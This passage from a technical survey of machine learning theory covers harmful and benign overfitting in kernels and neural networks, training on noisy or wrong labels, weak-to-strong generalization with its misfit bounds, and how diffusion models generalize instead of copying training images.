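The larger of the two parts determines the interpolator's test error. For β above 0.6, that is the squared bias. A ridge penalty would increase it, so the best ridge estimator does no better than the interpolator, apart from a constant factor. Below 0.6, the variance is usually larger, and a penalty reduces it, so interpolation is harmful. Aerni and colleagues call this change a phase transition. The small filter with a penalty has the lowest error in the table, so the learner with the strongest matching bias predicts best, as long as it does not fit every label.

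The structure of the kernel matrix, which records how similar the training points are to each other, explains the transition. The matrix has a few strong directions, which contain the signal, and a remainder close to a multiple of the identity matrix. Because of this remainder, each training point is much more similar to itself than to the others, so an interpolator can fit a noisy label with a narrow spike at that point that barely affects predictions elsewhere.

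On fresh inputs, the remainder acts like a ridge penalty that the learner cannot remove. In the example, the ratio of signal strength to this built-in penalty is about n/(dq). For d = 1,000, that is about 125 with a filter of size 8 and about 4 with a filter of size 251, again ignoring constant factors. The interpolator therefore loses less than 1% of the signal with the small filter and about 20% with the large one. Adding a further penalty to reduce the noise can help with the small filter, but the built-in penalty is already too strong with the large one.

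Kernels that treat all directions of the input space alike have an even weaker bias. Very wide fully connected networks behave like such kernels when training barely changes their weights. For inputs on a sphere, *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) proves that these kernels can learn only the linear part of a function when the number of examples n is well above the input dimension d and well below d². With d = 1,000 and 100,000 examples, they would learn essentially nothing about a product of two input entries. The kernels' test error is also lowest when the ridge penalty goes to zero.

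### The training error of the best ridge estimator

A second theorem by Aerni and colleagues connects the transition to training error on the noisy labels. When the bias is strong, the training error of the best ridge estimator approaches the noise floor as d grows. With a weak bias, it stays below the noise floor by at least a fixed factor, so the best estimator has to fit part of the noise.

The proof depends on how much of the labels a ridge penalty λ leaves unfitted. Outside the few strong directions, that fraction is about

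λ / (c + λ),

where c is the size of the remainder. Training error is proportional to the square of this fraction. With c = 1 and λ = 1, the estimator leaves half of the noise unfitted, and its training error is about a quarter of the noise floor. With λ = 99, it is 98% of the noise floor. Under a strong bias, the best λ grows without limit, so the fraction tends to 1. Under a weak bias, the best λ stays bounded.

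The dimension d may have to be very large before the estimator gets close to its limiting behavior. For β = 0.3, the best λ grows like d^0.225, which is only about 5 at d = 1,000 if the constant factors are 1. At that value, the estimator still fits about a sixth of the noise.

Both theorems cover one input distribution and compare only ridge penalties for the same kernel. According to Aerni and colleagues, the proofs extend easily to other kinds of noise and other true functions, but other input distributions would require new results on random matrices. The theorems are also restricted to high dimensions, and they point out that fitting noise exactly generally harms prediction with such kernels in low dimensions. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that nearly all work on benign overfitting in neural networks likewise assumes many more dimensions than data points.

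### Equal predictions with different training errors

Because of the built-in penalty, two learners can also make the same predictions on fresh inputs but have very different training errors. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, analyze a model in which this is easy to calculate. Most of the labels, each +1 or −1, follow a linear rule, and the rest are random. The kernel matrix is close to a linear part plus a multiple of the identity.

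Let b be the size of the identity part relative to the linear part, and let ℓ be an added ridge penalty in the same units. In a direction where the linear part has eigenvalue s, the two relevant fractions are

share that reaches fresh predictions = s / (s + b + ℓ),

share left unfitted in training = ℓ / (s + b + ℓ).

Predictions on new data depend only on the sum b + ℓ, except for their overall scale, which doesn't affect yes-or-no answers. The fit to the training data also depends on how much of that sum is ℓ.

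If 10% of the labels are random, the best value of b + ℓ is 0.94. A learner with b = 0.94 and no added penalty (ℓ = 0) reaches this value and fits every training label exactly. A second learner reaches it with an almost linear kernel (b near 0) and a penalty of ℓ = 0.94. With 1.5 training points per input dimension, the second learner's squared training error is 0.32, about a third of what it would get by always predicting zero. Both learners misclassify 24.6% of new, correctly labeled inputs.

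The linear regression theorem is about linear models. A linear model uses the same weights for training points and fresh points, so it can't add a spike at one training point without changing its predictions elsewhere.

This reasoning also limits the weak-bias half of the result by Aerni and colleagues. Replacing the remainder in their kernel with a ridge penalty of the same size should leave predictions on new data almost unchanged, but the model would no longer fit most of the noise. So the best ridge estimator with their kernel must fit noise, but a learner with a different kernel may not need to.

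Boncoraglio and Zdeborová use their model to determine when early stopping helps. Early stopping, a common alternative to a ridge penalty, means ending training before the learner has fully fitted its data. If b is below its best value, the test error falls and then rises as training continues, so stopping early is better than interpolating. If b is at or above its best value, the test error keeps falling until the learner has fitted every label.

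The boundary depends only on the fraction of random labels, not on the amount of data. For one kernel in the paper, early stopping starts to help once more than about 26% of the labels are random. The gains marked on the paper's diagram are only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. When b is too small, the best ridge penalty also does slightly better than the best stopping time.

### Small networks that ignore flipped labels

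Aerni and colleagues looked for the same transition in neural networks, which the kernel theorems don't cover because the networks learn their own features. They built a task for which they knew the right inductive bias. Each image was 32 by 32 pixels and contained ten shapes, either all circles or all crosses, each at most 5 by 5 pixels. The network had to classify the images by shape.

The network had a single convolutional layer, whose filters scanned the image for local patterns. Only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the image passed to the two ordinary layers that followed. The filter size therefore limited how large a patch could directly influence the answer. A filter of size 5 was just large enough to contain any of the shapes. At size 32, the filter covered the whole image, which made the network fully connected.

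They trained the networks on 200 images, 40 of them with flipped labels, until the networks fitted every label. For each filter size, they trained 15 networks on each of five datasets and tested them on 100,000 correctly labeled images per dataset. They then compared the final network with the version that had the lowest test error during training.

Networks with small filters, which have a strong inductive bias, had their lowest test error when stopped early. At that point they had a training error of about 20%, equal to the noise floor, because they fitted none of the flipped training labels. Networks with large filters had their lowest test error after fitting all the flipped labels, so stopping early did not help.

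Exact figures are available for the smallest filter size in two very wide versions of the network.

| Filters of size 5 | Parameters | Test error, stopped early | Test error after fitting every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 289,281 | 0.0062% | 3.63% |
| 2,048 | 578,049 | 0.0049% | 3.37% |

The wider network has nearly 2,900 parameters per training image, so it could easily fit the flipped labels. Fitting them made its test error almost 700 times higher. On clean data, fitting every label was harmless at all filter sizes, and the smallest filter gave the lowest test error.

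Small filters also have fewer parameters, which could instead explain the difference. Networks barely large enough to fit their data often handle noise badly, and they improve as they grow. Aerni and colleagues tested this explanation by widening the networks. A network with 512 filters of size 5 has about 145,000 parameters, more than the 127,000 of a network with 128 filters of size 27. Only the network with small filters benefited from early stopping, so the number of parameters does not explain the difference.

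The comparison still has a practical limitation because Aerni and colleagues chose the stopping point using the true test error. An engineer would have to estimate that error from held-back data, and with only 200 images to divide between training and validation, the estimate would be much rougher.

### Rotated satellite images

Another experiment used real satellite images and a standard architecture. The images came from EuroSAT, which covers ten types of land use, and rotating an image doesn't change its type. Aerni and colleagues took 7,680 training images and gave 20% of them wrong labels. They then added rotated copies of each image, up to 12 in total at equally spaced angles, each with the same label as the original. Adding more copies pushes the network more strongly toward predictions that don't depend on rotation.

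The experiments used residual networks, a common type of image classifier, with about 6 million parameters. When trained on 12 rotations of each image, the networks had fitted almost none of the wrong labels at their best stopping point. With a single orientation per image, they had fitted more than half of them by that point. Even two orientations, 180 degrees apart, were enough to make exact fitting harmful. The pattern was the same for networks with about 24 million parameters.

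More rotations also change the training task, because a network that fits a wrong label has to fit it on up to 12 correlated images, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the inductive bias. The larger networks make it less likely that a shortage of parameters caused the effect.

Both experiments are consistent with the kernel theorems, but they do not prove anything about networks in general. They compare the same network at different points in training, so a weakly biased network that predicts best after fitting every flipped label might still predict worse than another method that leaves those labels unfitted.

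### When larger networks gain nothing from stopping

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová report that early stopping does not visibly help some larger networks. They trained image classifiers on 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 cars from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The cats and dogs had their correct labels, but each car was labeled "cat" or "dog" at random. The test set contained only cats and dogs.

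In small or shallow networks, the test error fell at first and rose again as the network fitted the randomly labeled cars. In larger and deeper convolutional networks, the test error was lowest after the network had fitted every random label, and it rose little afterward. The pattern was similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs, which suggests that it didn't arise just because cars look nothing like the test images and are easy to memorize separately. It also persisted with other training methods, including data augmentation.

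These results are compatible with the filter-size experiment. A 5-pixel filter almost solves the circles-and-crosses task by itself, whereas no standard architecture is so closely suited to telling cats from dogs. Aerni and colleagues also regard typical large networks as weakly biased and expect little benefit from stopping them early. But Boncoraglio and Zdeborová varied size and depth, not how well the architecture matched the task, so their experiment does not test this explanation directly. They present the lack of benefit in large networks as an empirical hypothesis, and cite two theoretical studies from 2025, by Han and colleagues and by Montanari and Urbani, in which fitting noisy labels eventually made shallow networks predict worse.

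Other overparameterized learners can still benefit a great deal. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) tested boosted decision trees, which build a prediction by adding many small trees, on 1,024 examples with 20% label noise. Stopping early and giving each tree less weight reduced the excess error to a fifth of the original procedure's, which ran for all 200 rounds. The test made both changes together, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from stopping early.

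## Models trained on wrong labels

In the filter-size experiment, the networks that predicted best did not fit the 20% of labels that were flipped, but the other 80% were correct. Networks can also learn from training sets in which almost every label is wrong. Training error here uses the given labels, including the wrong ones, so even a perfect classifier has a very high training error on such a set. Test error uses correct labels on fresh points from the same distribution. Whether the network still finds the correct answers depends on the pattern of the errors. Random errors largely cancel, but a network can learn a systematic error as easily as the correct labels.

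### Diluting correct labels with random ones

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, started with correctly labeled images and added α copies of each, giving every copy a label drawn uniformly at random from all the classes. They then trained standard image classifiers of the time on the originals and copies together. The last two columns of the table are calculated from this design, not measured.

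| Dataset | Random labels per correct label (α) | Accuracy on correctly labeled test images | Training error of a perfect classifier | Training error of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 91% | 89% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 85% | 82% | 90% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 70% (correct label among the top five answers) | 83% | 99.9% |

In the MNIST experiment, each image has 101 labels. About 11 are correct, one by design and ten by chance, and each wrong digit appears about ten times. A perfect classifier therefore disagrees with 89.1% of the training labels. A network that is right on 91% of the images and has memorized none of the labels disagrees with 89.2%. Random guessing disagrees with about 90%, so training error alone hardly distinguishes the network from guessing.

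Fitting these labels more closely would be a mistake. No function can match all 101 labels of an image, so the lowest possible training error, about 85%, comes from giving each image its own most frequent label. That label is right for only about 15% of the images, because the count of each wrong digit varies by about three from image to image, which hides the correct label's lead of one.

The networks could not have memorized the noise completely, because the same images carried conflicting labels. To test whether this explained their result, Rolnick and colleagues took 2,500 correctly labeled MNIST images and put the random labels either on those images or on different ones. Accuracy was essentially the same in both cases. Architecture mattered more. At α = 100, a convolutional network reached 91% accuracy, while a perceptron, the simplest model they tried, reached 40%.

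### Why random errors cancel

MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit. At α = 100, the images of threes have 606,000 labels, of which about 66,000 are "3" and about 60,000 are each of the other digits. These counts vary by only a few hundred by chance, so the correct label has a clear lead. A learner can use that lead only if its inductive bias makes it treat different images of a three alike.

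The loss function shows the same effect. With uniformly random labels and cross-entropy loss, the average loss over many examples is

noisy loss = (clean loss + α × average of −log p over all classes) / (1 + α),

where p is the probability that the model gives to a class. The term multiplied by α is the same whichever class is correct, and it only pulls the probabilities toward equality. At α = 100, the best prediction gives the correct digit a probability of 10.9% and every other digit 9.9%. The model is very unsure, but its top answer is right.

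Rolnick and colleagues trained a small network directly on this averaged loss, and its accuracy did not fall as α rose. Ordinary training uses small batches of examples, so the random labels cancel only partly. Raising the batch size from 32 to 256 made the network more robust. Noisier data also required a lower learning rate.

It takes a lot of data for the random labels to cancel out. With n correct labels and αn random ones, the correct label's lead grows in proportion to n and the chance variation in proportion to √(αn), so n must grow in proportion to α to keep their ratio fixed. In experiments, the required n grew slightly faster than that overall. On MNIST, 90% accuracy took about 2,000 correct labels at α = 10 (22,000 labels in total) and 10,000 at α = 50 (510,000 in total). For the same number of labels, correct ones always gave better results.

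In another experiment, with α = 20, some wrong labels were more common than others. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. If a wrong label is more frequent than the correct one for some kind of image, more data only strengthens the evidence for the wrong label.

A model trained on partly random labels can predict well even with a low training error. In the 2026 experiments by Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, larger image classifiers predicted best after fitting every random label.

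### Labels from a weaker model

When a model supplies the labels, its errors are systematic because it tends to mislabel the same kinds of input. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong models were usually more accurate than those labels. They intended the experiment as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

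They first fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the teacher, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure of success was

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

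The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the computation used to pretrain them varied by up to seven orders of magnitude. The three kinds of task were answering yes-or-no questions from 22 language datasets, finding the best move in chess puzzles, and predicting which of several ChatGPT responses people preferred.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on the teacher's labels |
|---|---|
| Language | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students |
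| Chess | Close to 0 with the smallest teachers, above 40% for some pairs close in size |
| Human preferences | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

On the language tasks, results improved greatly with an added loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this term raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess, it helped to train a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before. No method worked well on every task.

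Students trained without the additional term agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they had copied some of the teachers' mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, even though they had more capacity to copy them. A few students trained with the additional term agreed with the correct answers, which they had never seen, more often than they agreed with their teachers, whose labels they were trained on.

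The student copied the teacher more as training went on. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on the correct labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping when this accuracy was highest recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Using the teacher's labels to decide when to stop gave only about a third of that gain.

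The student's useful bias comes mostly from pretraining on enormous amounts of other data. Burns and colleagues caution that this data included human-written answers to similar problems, which may have made the student's knowledge unusually easy to bring out. So the result does not show that architecture alone can correct a teacher's mistakes.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) applies the procedure to newer open models on 15 of the language tasks, with four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion. It considers complementary knowledge as an explanation for how a student that is 60% accurate before training can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is 70% accurate. On 1,000 questions, for example, the student might correct 100 of the teacher's 300 mistakes but miss 50 of the 700 questions the teacher got right, for a total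 of 750 correct. The paper therefore measures how similar the two models are before training, as a possible predictor of the gain.

### When disagreement equals improvement

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a student improves on its teacher by at least the amount it disagrees with the teacher. This disagreement, called the misfit, is the student's error measured against the teacher's labels, so a high value would normally look like a failure.

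Let F be the true function, T the teacher and S the student, and let D(f, g) be the expected squared difference between two functions on fresh inputs. The student is the function closest to the teacher in some permitted class, which is convex and contains F. A class is convex if it contains every blend of any two of its members. The misfit inequality is then

D(S, F) ≤ D(T, F) − D(S, T).

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

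To prove this, move a fraction t of the way from the student toward the truth, to the function S + t(F − S). Convexity guarantees that this function is permitted. It can't be closer to the teacher than S, because S is the closest permitted function. Its distance from the teacher is

D(S, T) + 2t E[(S − T)(F − S)] + t² D(S, F),

where E is the average over inputs. Since this is at least D(S, T), the last two terms together can't be negative. Dividing them by t and letting t shrink to zero gives

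E[(S − T)(F − S)] ≥ 0.

The teacher's error can also be expanded around the student:

D(T, F) = D(S, T) + D(S, F) + 2E[(S − T)(F − S)].

The last term is not negative, so the teacher's error is at least the sum of the other two terms, which is the inequality. Geometrically, the student is the projection of the teacher onto the class. The lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the distances satisfy a version of Pythagoras's theorem.

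When training adjusts only a network's last linear layer, the permitted functions are all the weighted sums of a fixed set of features. The angle is then exactly a right angle, and the improvement equals the disagreement.

Without convexity, the inequality can fail badly. Suppose the only permitted functions are the constants 0 and 1, the truth is 0, and the teacher always outputs 0.6. Training gives the student the constant 1, which is closer to the teacher's output than 0 is. The disagreement is 0.16 and the teacher's error is 0.36, so the inequality would limit the student's error to 0.20, but the actual error is 1. The functions that a whole neural network can express generally do not form a convex class, because the average of two networks usually can't be expressed by a network of the same size. Charikar and colleagues tried three nonconvex classes, made by adding a nonlinear step after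 the last layer, and the improvement still closely matched the disagreement.

The proof also extends, with correction terms, to a student that sees finitely many labels and whose class of functions only approximates the truth. If the best function in that class has an error of 0.01, the correction terms in the proof add about 0.13 or more to the example's bound of 0.18, so the bound no longer guarantees that the student beats the teacher. The terms for a finite sample shrink only in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of labels.

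In their tests on synthetic data, the improvement was almost exactly equal to the disagreement. Predictions of molecular properties followed the same trend less exactly. On one dataset, Lipop, they trained the same student on labels from each of eight teachers. The student's error was always higher than the teacher's error minus the disagreement, by 0.04 to 0.17, so the correction terms mattered. The student with the smallest difference still had the lowest error, so the difference was useful for choosing a teacher.

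*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result from the squared loss to a broader family of losses. For classification, the extended result bounds the reduction in cross-entropy by a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ.

### Stopping before the student copies the teacher

The misfit inequality guarantees no gain when the student can reproduce the teacher exactly, because their disagreement is then zero. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a student can still outperform the teacher if training stops early.

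The teacher and student are both networks with two layers. The first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. The teacher has few units and trains on unlimited correctly labeled data, so its errors come only from having too few units. The student has many more units, starts with all its output weights at zero and trains on the teacher's predictions.

The student learns some components of the teacher's function faster than others. If a component has strength ψ in the student's kernel, then after training for a time t the student has learned a fraction

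1 − exp(−ψt)

of it. Early stopping helps if the truth lies mostly in strong components and the teacher's errors lie mostly in weak ones.

For example, suppose the true function has a mean square of 1 and the teacher's error is 0.1. Because the teacher is the best function of its size, its error is uncorrelated with its predictions, so the teacher equals 0.9 times the truth plus an unrelated part with a mean square of 0.09. The missing tenth of the truth contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the error, and the unrelated part contributes the other 0.09. If the truth has strength 1 and the unrelated part has strength 0.01, the student develops as follows.

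| Training time | Disagreement with the teacher | Error against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.198 | 0.186 |
| 7 | 0.078 | 0.0106 |
| 50 | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| 500 | 0.000 | 0.099 |

At time 7, the student has almost fully learned the part of the teacher's output that matches the truth, and has learned very little of the unrelated part. Its error is a little more than a tenth of the teacher's. Training longer reduces its disagreement with the teacher but raises its error back toward 0.1.

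Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate when this works for inputs on a high-dimensional sphere. Functions on a sphere split into components of increasing degree, much as a sound splits into frequencies, and the student learns low degrees first. Training should stop after the student has learned the highest degree in the true function but before it reaches the degrees at the limit of the teacher's capacity, where the teacher's errors are concentrated. Their formulas rely on an assumption about randomness that they support with simulations but don't prove.

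### How large the gain can be

Even at the best stopping time, the student in the example can't get below an error of 0.01. It can discard the unrelated part, but it never sees the tenth of the truth that is missing from the teacher's answers. Medvedev and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. If the true function has a mean square of 1, then at every stopping time

student's error ≥ ¾ × (teacher's error)².

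A geometric argument gives the same constant. Measure the length of a function by its root mean square, and let L be the teacher's error. The student has learned a fraction between 0 and 1 of each of the teacher's components, so its distance from half the teacher's function is at most half the teacher's length, or √(1 − L)/2. The truth is at a distance of √(L + (1 − L)/4) from the same midpoint. The student's distance from the truth is therefore at least

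√(L + (1 − L)/4) − √(1 − L)/2.

For every L between 0 and 1, this is at least √3/2 times L, and squaring it gives the bound.

The student's error is therefore at least 0.0075 when the teacher's error is 0.1, and at least 0.000075 when the teacher's error is 0.01. A better teacher allows a larger improvement relative to its own error. Oliveira and Paquette find that students can reach this quadratic rate, up to a constant factor, when the true function consists of a single degree that the teacher has the capacity to learn.

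The student can do worse when the truth mixes parts of different degrees. In one of their examples, the student must train for so long to learn a small high-degree part that it also copies some of the teacher's errors. Its lowest error then scales as the teacher's error to the power 5/3 instead of 2. If part of the truth is beyond the teacher's capacity, early stopping may give only a constant-factor improvement.

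This limit is close to the kind of lower bound one would want for full neural networks. It applies to an overparameterized student of any width, however well its features suit the problem. But it bounds the student's error in terms of the teacher's error, not the student's training error. It also requires the student to start from zero. A student that pretraining has brought close to the truth can stay there, so the bound doesn't cover the language models that Burns and colleagues used.

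For the quadratic limit to hold, the teacher must also be the best function of its size. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies teachers that train on limited data and may fit its noise. With more data, the student's error can shrink at the best possible rate, even in some cases where the teacher's error doesn't shrink at all. Such a student eventually beats the quadratic limit, because the noise has added errors to the teacher's function without removing the truth from it.

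Other proofs allow the first layer to learn. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a two-layer convolutional student with a linear teacher. According to Oliveira and Paquette, early stopping also helps that student when data are abundant. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies two-layer networks that learn to predict rewards. It calls it an open question whether ordinary step-by-step training can provably learn new features from a weak teacher while preserving the student's other abilities.

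### Disagreement from failure to learn

A student can also disagree with its teacher because it has learned too little. In the table of training times, the student disagrees with the teacher most at time 0, before it has learned anything. At time 1, its disagreement is more than twice as high as at time 7, and its error is nearly 18 times as high.

Charikar and colleagues demonstrate the problem by swapping the roles of their models, so that the more accurate one is the teacher. The disagreement then measures how much accuracy the student loses. If the teacher is perfect, a disagreement of 0.12 means a student error of 0.12. The teacher was also the stronger model, without a deliberate swap, when they gave both models very little pretraining data, because the smaller model, which was the teacher, learned better features than the larger one.

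Under the misfit inequality, two conditions rule out this kind of failure: the student's class contains the truth, and the student has found the function in that class closest to the teacher. No function in the class could then reduce the remaining disagreement, so it can't come from stopping training too soon. Since the class contains the truth, the inequality guarantees that the student improves on the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

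The inequality also provides a partial check on the idealized conditions. A student's error can't be negative, so when the conditions hold, the disagreement can't exceed the teacher's error. On a second molecular dataset, ESOL, the disagreement exceeded the teacher's error for four of the eight teachers, so the conditions did not hold there. A disagreement below the teacher's error doesn't prove that the conditions hold.

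The number of labels can also determine which kind of disagreement occurs. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study linear regression in which the teacher and student use the same class and the same training rule, without early stopping or a penalty. The student beats the teacher exactly when the number of teacher-labeled examples lies in an intermediate range. It learns too little of the truth from fewer examples and copies the teacher's noise if given more. Because the teacher's predictions are themselves linear, the student fits all its training labels exactly, even when it beats the teacher, and disagrees with the teacher only on other inputs.

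The most direct test is to check whether the student disagrees with the teacher mostly where the teacher is wrong. Suppose the teacher answers 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly and the student disagrees with it on 200, so the student's training error is 20% wherever the disagreements fall. If 150 of them are on the teacher's mistakes, the student is right on those 150 and on 650 of the questions the teacher got right, for a total of 800. If the disagreements are spread evenly over all the questions, only 60 are on the teacher's mistakes, and the student is right on 60 + 560 = 620.

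Burns and colleagues measured the student's agreement with the teacher separately on questions the teacher got right and questions it got wrong. The additional loss term improved accuracy because it reduced agreement mainly on the questions the teacher got wrong. This test needs correct labels for at least a sample of the questions, because you can't tell which model is wrong from the teacher's labels or the student's training error.

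## Diffusion models that stop short of their training optimum

Wrong labels are one reason not to fit training data as closely as possible, but fitting it that closely can be a problem even when the data is flawless. Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. A diffusion model that reached the lowest possible training loss could only return images from its training set.

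### Learning to remove noise

A diffusion model learns to estimate a training image x from a noisy copy y, made by adding random noise to every pixel of x. Its loss is the squared difference between the estimate and x, averaged over the images and over many draws of the noise. The noise level σ ranges from barely visible to so strong that the image disappears. Here, training loss and test loss mean this denoising loss on the training images and on test images from the same distribution.

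To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates the clean image, and the program moves the current image a small step toward that estimate. To go from noise level 1.0 to 0.9, for example, the program keeps 90% of the difference between the current image and the estimate. It repeats this with a new estimate at each level until no noise is left.

### The optimum on a finite training set

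Under squared loss, the best estimate is again the posterior mean, a probability-weighted average of the possible answers. With a training set of n images, the only possible answers are those n images. Because the noise follows a bell curve, the probability that y came from a particular image falls with the squared distance between them. The exact minimizer of the training loss is therefore

estimate(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖²/2σ²).

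At high noise levels, the weights are spread over many training images and the estimate is blurry. As the noise falls, the nearest training image gets more weight. The current image then moves closer to that training image, which raises its weight further. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes this feedback and explains why the process ends at a single training image.

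Suppose there are 1,000 training images of 1,024 pixels, and every pixel value is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise also has variance 1. Given a noisy training image, the formula puts a weight below 10⁻³⁰⁰ on each of the other 999 training images, so its training loss is practically zero. Given a noisy fresh image, it usually returns the nearest training image, and its squared error is about 1.8 per pixel. The best rule for the whole population halves every pixel value and has a squared error of 0.5 per pixel on both training and fresh images.

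The better denoiser's training loss is far above the minimum. However, neither denoiser does better on fresh images than on training images, so the example is consistent with the exchange argument for exact minimizers.

Kamb and Ganguli conclude that any originality in a diffusion model's output must come from its failure to reach the training optimum. But most ways of missing that optimum would produce garbage, so some inductive bias must explain why these networks produce convincing new pictures instead.

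### Different training sets, the same faces

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, tested how much a network's output depends on the particular images it trained on. They trained two U-Nets, a standard convolutional design for processing images, each with 7.6 million parameters. The training data were face photographs from the CelebA collection, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels, and the two networks had no training image in common. They then generated images from both networks, starting from the same noise.

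When the two networks had 1 to 100 training images each, they produced near-copies of their own training images. With 1,000 images each, their outputs resembled a training image but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled the images in their training sets. As the training sets grew, the training loss generally rose and the test loss fell, until the two losses matched at every noise level.

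With 100,000 training images, the choice of individual images hardly affected the result. Both networks could still be wrong about the true distribution of faces in the same way, so Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined what the networks had learned. In effect, each network splits a noisy image into patterns, keeps the ones that are probably signal and shrinks the rest. The patterns are waves that follow the outlines and smooth areas of that particular image.

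Three further tests suggest that this preference belongs to the networks and not just to photographs of faces:

- On artificial images with smooth regions and smooth edges, for which such wave patterns are close to ideal, the networks denoised about as well as theory allows.
- On images of a single disk that varied only in position, size and brightness, an ideal denoiser would keep just five patterns when the noise is low. The networks also kept some unnecessary waves, and so removed less noise than they could have.
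- When the pixels of every face were rearranged in the same way, no information was lost, but the networks performed much worse.

*On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) finds further evidence of this bias in convolutional networks, but apparently not in transformers, the other main architecture for diffusion models. Wave patterns therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### Mosaics of training patches

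Kamb and Ganguli start from two properties of convolutional networks. The first is locality, which means that the estimate for each pixel depends only on a patch of the image around it. The second is translation symmetry, which means that the network applies the same rule at every position, so shifting the input shifts the output. They then calculate which function has the lowest training loss among all functions with these properties.

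The answer is the earlier formula with patches in place of whole images. It estimates each pixel as a weighted average of the center pixels of all training patches, with weights that depend on how closely each patch matches the one around that pixel. Different parts of the picture can therefore move toward different training images. Symmetry and locality together allow a mosaic of patches from anywhere in the training set. Symmetry alone would allow only shifted copies of training images, and locality alone would keep every patch in its original position.

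For example, suppose the training set contains one black image and one white image, and the patches are 3 by 3 pixels. The formula can produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority color of its patch, such as one with broad stripes. The number of such pictures grows exponentially with image size.

To test the formula, Kamb and Ganguli trained small residual networks and U-Nets on four datasets. For each combination, they gave the formula and the network the same 100 noise inputs and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. The table gives the median r², which is 1 for a perfect match.

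| Dataset | Residual network: patch formula | Residual network: unrestricted optimum | U-Net: patch formula | U-Net: unrestricted optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The U-Net figure for faces comes from the formula with locality alone, which worked better there than the version with symmetry (0.85). Eyes and mouths appear in similar places in most of these photographs, so the position of each patch is useful information for a network.

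The unrestricted optimum, which only returns training images, reaches an r² of 0.80 in one case, so a fairly high r² doesn't by itself show that the mechanism is right. The patch formula's consistent advantage is stronger evidence. But Kamb and Ganguli had to measure the patch size at each noise level in the trained networks, and they cannot yet predict it. It shrinks from a large part of the image to 3 by 3 pixels as generation proceeds.

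The formula also reproduces some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of the picture turn into legs independently.

Many diffusion models also use attention, which lets a network relate distant parts of an image. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, the patch formula's median r² falls to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the unrestricted optimum. The network often produces a coherent object where the formula produces only a mosaic.

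The source of the locality is also uncertain. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) cites a 2025 paper, *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, whose title attributes the locality to the data. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) builds on the patch formula and calls for a simpler account, in which the training data enter through only a few parameters.

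### How long it takes to start copying

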